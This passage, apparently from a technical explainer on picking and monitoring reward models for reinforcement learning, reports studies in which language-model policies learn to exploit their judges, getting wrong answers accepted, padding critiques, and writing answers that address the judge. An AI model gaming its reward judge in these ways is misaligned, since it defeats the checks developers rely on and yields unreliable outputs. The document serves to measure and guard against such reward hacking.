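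Debate lets the judge use some of the policy's own skill, but it complicates training. Half of each batch trained the critic, and the researchers cut the learning rate by a factor of four to keep training stable. They also had to cap the critic's length at between 50 and 150 words. In early runs without a cap, the critic won on almost every problem by writing at length, so the critic was now exploiting the judge's weakness instead of the policy. Kenton and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues in which the critic did learn to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

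### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

Wang tried to separate the two accounts by varying both the policy and the judge. The policies were Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 33 and 61 per cent of held-out GSM8K problems before reinforcement learning. The judges came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families and ranged from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each judge received a problem and a solution, without the reference answer, and output one word to indicate whether the final answer was correct. The reward depended on how much more probability the judge assigned to "Yes" than to "No". Training used GRPO for 150 to 250 steps with no KL penalty.

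To measure exploitation, Wang first set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80 per cent of the policy's correct answers at the start. The fooled fraction then shows how far the acceptance of wrong answers has moved from its starting rate towards 100 per cent:

fooled fraction = (current rate − starting rate) / (1 − starting rate)

With the 0.5B policy, the 3B Qwen judge accepted 26.5 per cent of wrong answers at the start and about 86 per cent in steps 101 to 150. The rate rose by about 59.5 percentage points out of a possible 73.5, which gives a fooled fraction of about 0.81. Wang calls the average fooled fraction over those steps the plateau.

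The judge's accuracy is its AUC on the policy's answers before training, which is the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The capability gap compares this with the policy's own accuracy on a log-odds scale:

gap = log(AUC / (1 − AUC)) − log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

A larger gap means that the judge is further ahead. Before running the second stage of the study, Wang picked out two pairs of runs in which the gap and the judge's accuracy point in opposite directions:

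| Pair | Policy | Qwen2.5 judge | Gap | Judge's AUC | Steps to a fooled fraction of 0.3 | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5B | 3B | 2.40 | 0.844 | 17 | 0.82 |
| A | 1.5B | 7B | 1.49 | 0.873 | 45 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.5B | 1.5B | 1.76 | 0.740 | 14 | 0.98 |
| B | 1.5B | 3B | 0.99 | 0.808 | 23 | 0.65 |

In both pairs, the judge with the larger lead over its policy was fooled sooner and ended up accepting more wrong answers. In pair A, the other judge took 3.5 times as long to reach a fooled fraction of 0.5, the threshold Wang originally specified. The size of the lead therefore did not determine how long a judge held out.

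But each pair changes both the policy and the judge, so perhaps weak policies simply go wrong faster. Comparing the two policies under the same judge shows how much of the difference this could explain.

| Judge | Steps to 0.3, 0.5B policy | Steps to 0.3, 1.5B policy | Plateau, 0.5B policy | Plateau, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 14 | 17 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 17 | 23 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
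| Llama 3.2 3B | 19 | 34 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49 | 45 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

Tripling the policy's size never made exploitation much worse by these measures, and in three of the four rows the larger policy took longer to fool the judge. Moving from the 3B to the 7B Qwen judge made far more difference than changing the policy. Under the 7B judge, however, the larger policy reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 in about 90 steps, compared with about 190 for the smaller one, which favours the gap account. Wang gives this result little weight because 0.5 is just above the plateau, where small fluctuations can change when a run reaches it.

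Across all 12 pairings, the plateau had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC (95 per cent interval −0.94 to −0.14), so policies tended to fool more accurate judges less. Its correlation with the gap was −0.30, with an interval that includes zero. The difference between the two correlations favours the judge account, but its interval also reaches zero. The gap is the judge's AUC on a log-odds scale minus a constant for each policy, so with only two policies, AUC and the gap are too closely related for 12 pairings to separate them formally.

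The advantage of larger judges within a family did not carry over from one family to another. With the same 0.5B policy, the three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters ended up far apart:

| Judge | AUC before training | Plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 0.85 |

The order matches their accuracy, but the plateau more than doubles with a difference of less than six points of AUC. For a developer with room for a 7B judge, the choice of model would have mattered more here than going up or down a size.

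The wrong answers that got through contained ordinary mistakes, not special phrases that tricked the judge. In one problem, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The 1.5B policy worked out all three numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted the solution. Among 220 such answers that Wang and an AI agent examined, the most common fault was a wrong approach to the problem (127), followed by arithmetic slips (54).

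None of the judges clearly improved its policy. No pairing raised held-out accuracy by more than 4 points, and accuracy collapsed under the weakest judges, in one case from 33 per cent to 2. Training on the answer key with the same settings raised the 1.5B policy's accuracy by 5.4 points but gave the 0.5B policy no detectable gain. The judges' errors were therefore a problem for the larger policy, but the smaller one may not have been able to learn much in so few steps even with the answer key.

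This differs from the result of Kenton and colleagues, whose judge raised accuracy before the policy learned to exploit it. Their judge wrote long assessments and gave eight verdicts, while Wang's gave one word. Good feedback could also improve their policy more.

### How far Wang's result reaches

Only one of Wang's judges, Qwen3-0.6B, was smaller than its policy, which had 1.5B parameters. It did no worse than the 1.5B Qwen2.5 judge. The fooled fraction reached 0.3 after 18 steps with the smaller judge and after 17 with the larger one. But this is weak evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than their policies, because the smaller judge was about as skilled as its policy, solving 58.5 per cent of the problems to the policy's 61 per cent. The two judges also came from different model generations, and the fooled fraction plateaued close to 1 with both, which left almost no room for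 a worse result.

This pairing also shows that AUC is a limited predictor. The 3B Llama judge had nearly the same AUC on the same policy's answers (0.697 against 0.702), but its plateau was 0.80 instead of 0.98. Wang limits the AUC finding to judges not trained for the job, and cites work by Huang and colleagues in which policies still exploited more accurate mathematics verifiers, especially fine-tuned ones. That fits the earlier experiments with trained judges, in which agreement with the gold evaluator did not predict how well a judge held up.

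The study was also limited to one task, one prompt, policies of at most 1.5 billion parameters, and two to four runs per pairing. Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model from Anthropic, performed all the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction, and Wang checked the results. Wang specified each stage before its runs and lists the deviations, which makes the work easier to trust than most small studies. However, nobody has yet repeated it with larger policies.

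### What "match or exceed" can mean

The advice that a reward model should match or exceed its policy could refer to parameter count, skill at the task, or accuracy in scoring the policy's answers.

A reward model doesn't need as many parameters as the policy to improve it, and having as many doesn't guarantee reliable rewards. InstructGPT's 6B reward model improved a policy 29 times its size. Wang's 7B Qwen judge was about 15 times larger than the 0.5B policy, but it eventually accepted 47 per cent of the policy's wrong answers.

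The reward model doesn't need to be better at the task than the policy, either. Flash Lite trained a policy to solve more problems than Flash Lite could solve itself. But the policy then got worse, so a weaker judge may be enough for a short run that someone stops in time, and inadequate for a long one. In Wang's experiments, greater skill was not sufficient. The 1.5B Qwen judge solved 60.5 per cent of the held-out problems and the 0.5B policy solved 33 per cent, yet training against this judge reduced the policy's accuracy to 9 per cent. The judge had to give a one-word verdict, which left it no room to work out the problems.

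The closest thing to a requirement is that the reward model score the policy's answers accurately. If it cannot tell the policy's better answers from its worse ones, the policy cannot learn anything useful from the reward. "Match or exceed" describes this requirement poorly, because the policy has no comparable score to match. High accuracy at the start of training is not enough, because the reward model must also be accurate on the answers the policy writes after hundreds of updates.

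Defined this way, accuracy depends partly on the policy, which makes the two accounts more compatible. Before any reinforcement learning, all four judges that Wang paired with both policies had a lower AUC on the 1.5B policy's answers than on the 0.5B policy's. The drop ranged from 1 to 7 points and was smallest for the 7B judge. Replacing the 3B Qwen judge with the 7B one raised AUC by 4 to 7 points. For these small models, a policy three times as large therefore needed a somewhat better judge to keep the same accuracy, but not necessarily one three times as large.

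## Testing the choice in a small run and revising it during training

Results from other developers can narrow the list of reward models, but they depend on the policy, the prompts and the comparisons. A developer can test the remaining candidates on its own policy, first by scoring answers the policy has already written and then in a short training run. Some problems appear only later, so the checks need to continue during the main run.

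### Scoring the policy's own answers

Public benchmarks compare answers from many models, but during training a reward model has to rank answers from a single policy, which can be harder. In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) had two Llama 2 policies answer 1,000 questions from Stack Exchange and asked people which answer in each pair they preferred. The team's best reward model disagreed with people on about 40 per cent of the pairs (35 per cent according to the abstract), even though it was good at separating the dataset's good answers from worse ones. Human inconsistency, which also limited the measured accuracy of InstructGPT's reward model, probably explains some of the disagreement.

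This kind of test can rule out a candidate before any training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares possible judges by having them mark a 7B policy's answers against rubrics, then checking their marks against the majority vote of three stronger models from different companies. On medical prompts, gpt-oss-120b's marks matched the majority vote on 92 per cent of criteria and gpt-oss-20b's on 90 per cent. Qwen3-30B-A3B's matched on only 62 per cent, and it wrongly credited 37 per cent of all criteria. A developer who chose by total parameter count would have picked it over the 20B model.

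A reward model can also rank answers correctly and still be a poor choice because it barely separates them. Suppose one reward model gives four answers scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0, and another gives them 1.01, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99. Both have the same accuracy, but they differ in *reward variance*:

reward variance = average of (score − average score for that prompt)²

This is 0.5 for the first model and 0.00005 for the second. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that low reward variance slows training however accurate the reward model is. If the answers that the policy is likely to give all score about the same, no answer stands out from the baseline and the updates are tiny. The proof gives a minimum time for reaching a given improvement:

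minimum time ∝ (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

With a variance 10,000 times smaller, the minimum is about 22 times longer.

One experiment tested this by training a 2.8B policy against several reward models, which had learned from different mixes of comparisons between the policy's own answers and comparisons between other models' answers. Another, artificial reward model used the gold evaluator's scores but divided them by 1,000 on half the prompts, which kept the ranking of answers to each prompt the same.

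| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers only | 66% | 63% | 0.63 |
| Trained on an equal mix | 64% | 76% | 0.56 |
| Trained on other models' answers only | 59% | 76% | 0.31 |
| Gold evaluator with shrunken scores | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |
| Gold evaluator | 100% | 100% | 0.26 |

The shrunken gold evaluator raised the gold score more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, even the unmodified gold evaluator trained the policy more slowly than one of the learned reward models. In longer runs, policies trained with learned reward models levelled off sooner and sometimes got worse, so spread matters most early in training and accuracy matters more later.

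Across six reward models, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in gold score was 0.83, but it fell to between 0.26 and 0.41 in three repeats with other policies or another gold evaluator. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain better in all four experiments, though in one the correlation was still only 0.29. It is unclear how much of this applies to GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation and so would undo a uniform shrinkage of the rewards. Razin and colleagues tested the artificial reward model only with RLOO, a related method without that division. In preliminary experiments, however, they found that rescaling rewards did not change the overall pattern, and they note that rescaling also amplifies noise in the updates.

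In a test using GRPO, the best reward model differed between two policies of about the same size. Of four public reward models, a 3B one produced the largest gain for an instruction-tuned Llama policy. For a Pythia policy, it produced about half the gain that a 2B reward model did (0.067 against 0.131).

Their variance measurement is easy to copy. They sampled ten answers to each of 500 training prompts, rescaled all 5,000 scores to a variance of 1, and averaged the variance within each prompt. The result is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt, while the rest comes from differences between prompts, which the baseline removes during training.

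Measuring accuracy takes more work because someone has to label pairs of these answers. If two candidate reward models disagree on a fifth of the pairs, a developer needs about 2,000 labelled pairs to detect a two-percentage-point difference in accuracy.

### A short pilot with a held-out evaluator

Since accuracy at the start is an imperfect guide to exploitation, the next step is to train the policy briefly against each remaining candidate and have a separate, stronger evaluator score the results. This evaluator should come from a different model family and should not have labelled the training comparisons. (Pilot runs can also test different budget splits, as in Wilhelm and Kao's protocol.)

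The *exploitation rate* from the rubric study is a useful measurement at this stage. Every 25 steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, weighted by their importance in the rubric, that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, it rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical prompts and from 63 to 75 per cent on science prompts. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent on medical prompts and between 19 and 28 per cent on science prompts. The two judges were already far apart at the first check, so even a short pilot would have shown which was better.

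The pilot might not need the full-size policy. The study compared 7B, 14B and 32B policies, and for all three the exploitation rate started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points. The 7B run took roughly 580 GPU-hours and the 32B run about 3,100, so the smaller run would have exposed the same weakness in under a fifth of the GPU-hours. A smaller policy is probably less useful for choosing between two good reward models, because the best choice can differ between policies.

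A short pilot cannot reveal exploits that develop late in training, such as the fabricated refusals, so someone should keep reading samples of the policy's answers during the main run.

### Signs that the policy has outgrown its reward model

Overoptimization is usually the first sign, and the held-out evaluator can reveal it. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the medical policy's score on HealthBench, a separate benchmark with physician-written rubrics, peaked at step 200. By step 450 the policy had lost a quarter of its gain, but nothing in the training reward indicated that training should stop.

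A held-out score may stall because the policy has outgrown the reward model or because the policy has learned all it can from these prompts. To find out which, the developer can label some of the policy's latest answers and measure the reward model's accuracy on them. If accuracy has dropped since the start of training, the policy has moved beyond what the reward model can judge.

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so the rubric study also introduces a measure that needs only the policy, called the *self-internalization gap*. The researchers put the rubric in the policy's prompt and had it write ten answers to each of 300 test prompts. They then calculated how probable the policy found those answers with and without the rubric in view:

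gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

If the averages are −1.4 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.5. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same responses without the rubric that it would have written with the rubric.

This works because the policy already writes much better answers when it can see the rubric. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel scored those answers between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, at least 0.45 higher than the policy's ordinary answers at any checkpoint. This makes them a fairly stable target. When the policy starts to exploit the judge, its ordinary answers stop approaching that target and may move away from it.

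The researchers tested the gap as a stopping signal for the 7B, 14B and 32B policies and measured regret, the panel reward lost by not choosing the best checkpoint. Stopping where the gap was closest to zero gave a regret of at most 0.13 per cent, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 per cent for stopping where GPT-4o-mini's own reward was highest. The gap was closest to zero exactly at the panel's peak for the 7B and 14B policies, and 75 steps before it for the 32B policy. The benefit in these runs was small, since even the worse method lost less than 2 per cent, and the researchers ran each configuration only once.

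Measuring the gap requires a written rubric, so it misses anything the rubric leaves out. After a policy was trained on medical prompts with gpt-oss-120b, the panel preferred it to the untrained policy on 86 per cent of prompts when judging with the rubrics. Without the rubrics, the same three models preferred the untrained policy on 78 per cent. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and only 9 per cent was for being correct or leaving something out. A held-out evaluator should therefore judge some answers without the rubric.

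### Stopping, retraining or enlarging

The right remedy depends on what has gone wrong:

| What the developer sees | Likely cause | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores barely move, and reward variance is low | The reward model hardly separates the policy's answers | Train it on comparisons between those answers |
| Reward rises, the held-out score stalls, and accuracy on new answers has dropped | The policy has outgrown the reward model | Go back to the best checkpoint, then retrain the reward model if the budget allows |
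| The same, but accuracy was poor from the start | The reward model was never good enough | Use better data or a better or larger model |
| Both scores rise, but people dislike the answers | Both evaluators share a blind spot, or the rubric is incomplete | Change the rubric or the evaluator |

Stopping early costs almost nothing if the developer has saved checkpoints, but it can't add to the gains made so far.

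*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied the benefits of retraining the reward model. In each of four rounds, a 7B gold evaluator labelled 1,000 pairs of answers from the latest policy. The researchers trained a new 70M reward model on the labels and then trained a 410M policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. They ran most versions with eight random seeds.

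In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200. In the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but using only the latest 1,000 also prevented the collapse, so fresh comparisons helped even without a larger training set. The gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

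Retraining may help less than these experiments suggest if the reward model starts with plenty of data. Their first round had only 1,000 comparisons, well below the threshold of about 2,000 that Gao and colleagues found.

Wolf and colleagues also found that restarting each round from the original fine-tuned policy was safer than continuing from the latest one, because policies that continued often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization. This complicates the retraining formula from Gao and colleagues, in which the policy continues from where it stopped. However, every round ran for the full 6,000 steps with almost no KL penalty, so many policies were already badly overoptimized when the next round began. Continuing from a checkpoint saved before the decline might work better, but Wolf and colleagues did not test this.

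The evidence for enlarging the reward model is mixed. In the retraining experiments, 160M reward models consistently trained better policies than 70M ones. But Lu and colleagues found that agreement with people stayed at about 60 per cent when they moved from 7B to 70B base models. Accuracy on their standard test also rose only from 66.1 to 67.6 per cent (assuming that two column headings in their table are swapped), so the larger reward model was hardly better in the first place. Before another training run, a developer can test a larger reward model on pairs of responses from the stalled policy. If it isn't clearly more accurate on those, there is little reason to switch.

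Sometimes particular prompts cause the problem. Lu and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 deliberately worse answers to each prompt and measured how often and how far the reward model overrated them, giving more weight to answers the policy was likely to write. Removing the 20 per cent of prompts that did worst on this measure improved the trained policy by up to 4.5 per cent, while removing a random 20 per cent made no significant difference. Creating extra training examples for only the worst prompts worked about as well as creating them for every prompt.

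### A worked decision for a 32B policy

Suppose a developer wants to train a 32B policy on mostly open-ended requests with a budget of 10²⁰ operations. The candidates are an 8B scalar reward model, a 32B scalar reward model and an 8B thinking judge, all from the policy's lineage. No published study compares these three.

The estimates below assume that the developer uses GRPO with a reference model and 512 answers of 1,000 tokens each per step. The thinking judge writes 3,000 tokens per answer. Each candidate trains on 20,000 comparisons, and the judge trains on a stronger model's verdicts on the same answers. The compute for producing those verdicts and running the held-out evaluator comes from a separate budget. The compute figures follow from these assumptions and the earlier formulas, but the expected benefits are guesses based on studies of other models.

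| | 8B scalar | 32B scalar | 8B thinking judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the reward model, share of budget | 2% | 8% | 8% |
| Scoring, share of each step's operations | 5% | 17% | 17% |
| Policy training steps the budget allows | 570 | 470 | 470 |
| Memory for weights | 16 GB | 64 GB | 16 GB |
| Expected benefit (assumption) | The baseline | 0 to 1.5 points on benchmarks with answer keys, unclear on chat | Useful when it has a reference answer, unclear otherwise |
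| Warning signs | Accuracy on new answers drops early | Better accuracy in tests but no gain in the held-out score | Shorter verdicts, many ties, answers that address the judge |

The thinking judge saves only memory compared with the 32B scalar model, and it takes longer to return a verdict. Most of these prompts also lack a reference answer, so the developer drops the judge.

The 8B model allows 100 more training steps than the 32B model, but these may add little. Hou and colleagues found that sampling four times as many answers with the smaller reward model raised the policy's average by 0.7 to 1.1 points. If extra steps help at the same rate, 21 per cent more steps would add 0.1 to 0.15 points. The 32B model is worth testing because it only has to improve the policy by more than that.

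The developer trains both scalar models, scores 5,000 answers with each and runs a 40-step pilot with each. In these invented results, the 32B model ranks 71 per cent of 2,000 labelled pairs correctly and the 8B model 68 per cent, with similar reward variance. The held-out evaluator prefers the policy from the 32B pilot in 54 per cent of 1,000 comparisons, with a margin of error of 3 points. The developer chooses the 32B model and continues from its pilot, for a total of about 420 steps. Choosing the 32B model without testing would have left room for about 50 more steps. If the tests had shown no difference, the 8B model would have been the better choice, because it would have left room for about 55 more steps than the 32B model and used less memory.

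Suppose that at step 300 the reward is still rising, but the held-out score has been flat since step 250 and the reward model's accuracy on new answers has fallen to 62 per cent. Retraining the reward model on the old comparisons plus 2,000 new ones would use up about 43 of the remaining 120 steps, leaving too few to restart from the original policy and catch up. The developer could either retrain the reward model and continue from the step-200 checkpoint, which is an untested compromise, or stop and keep the step-250 checkpoint. A full restart would have been possible only if the developer had reserved budget for it before the main run.
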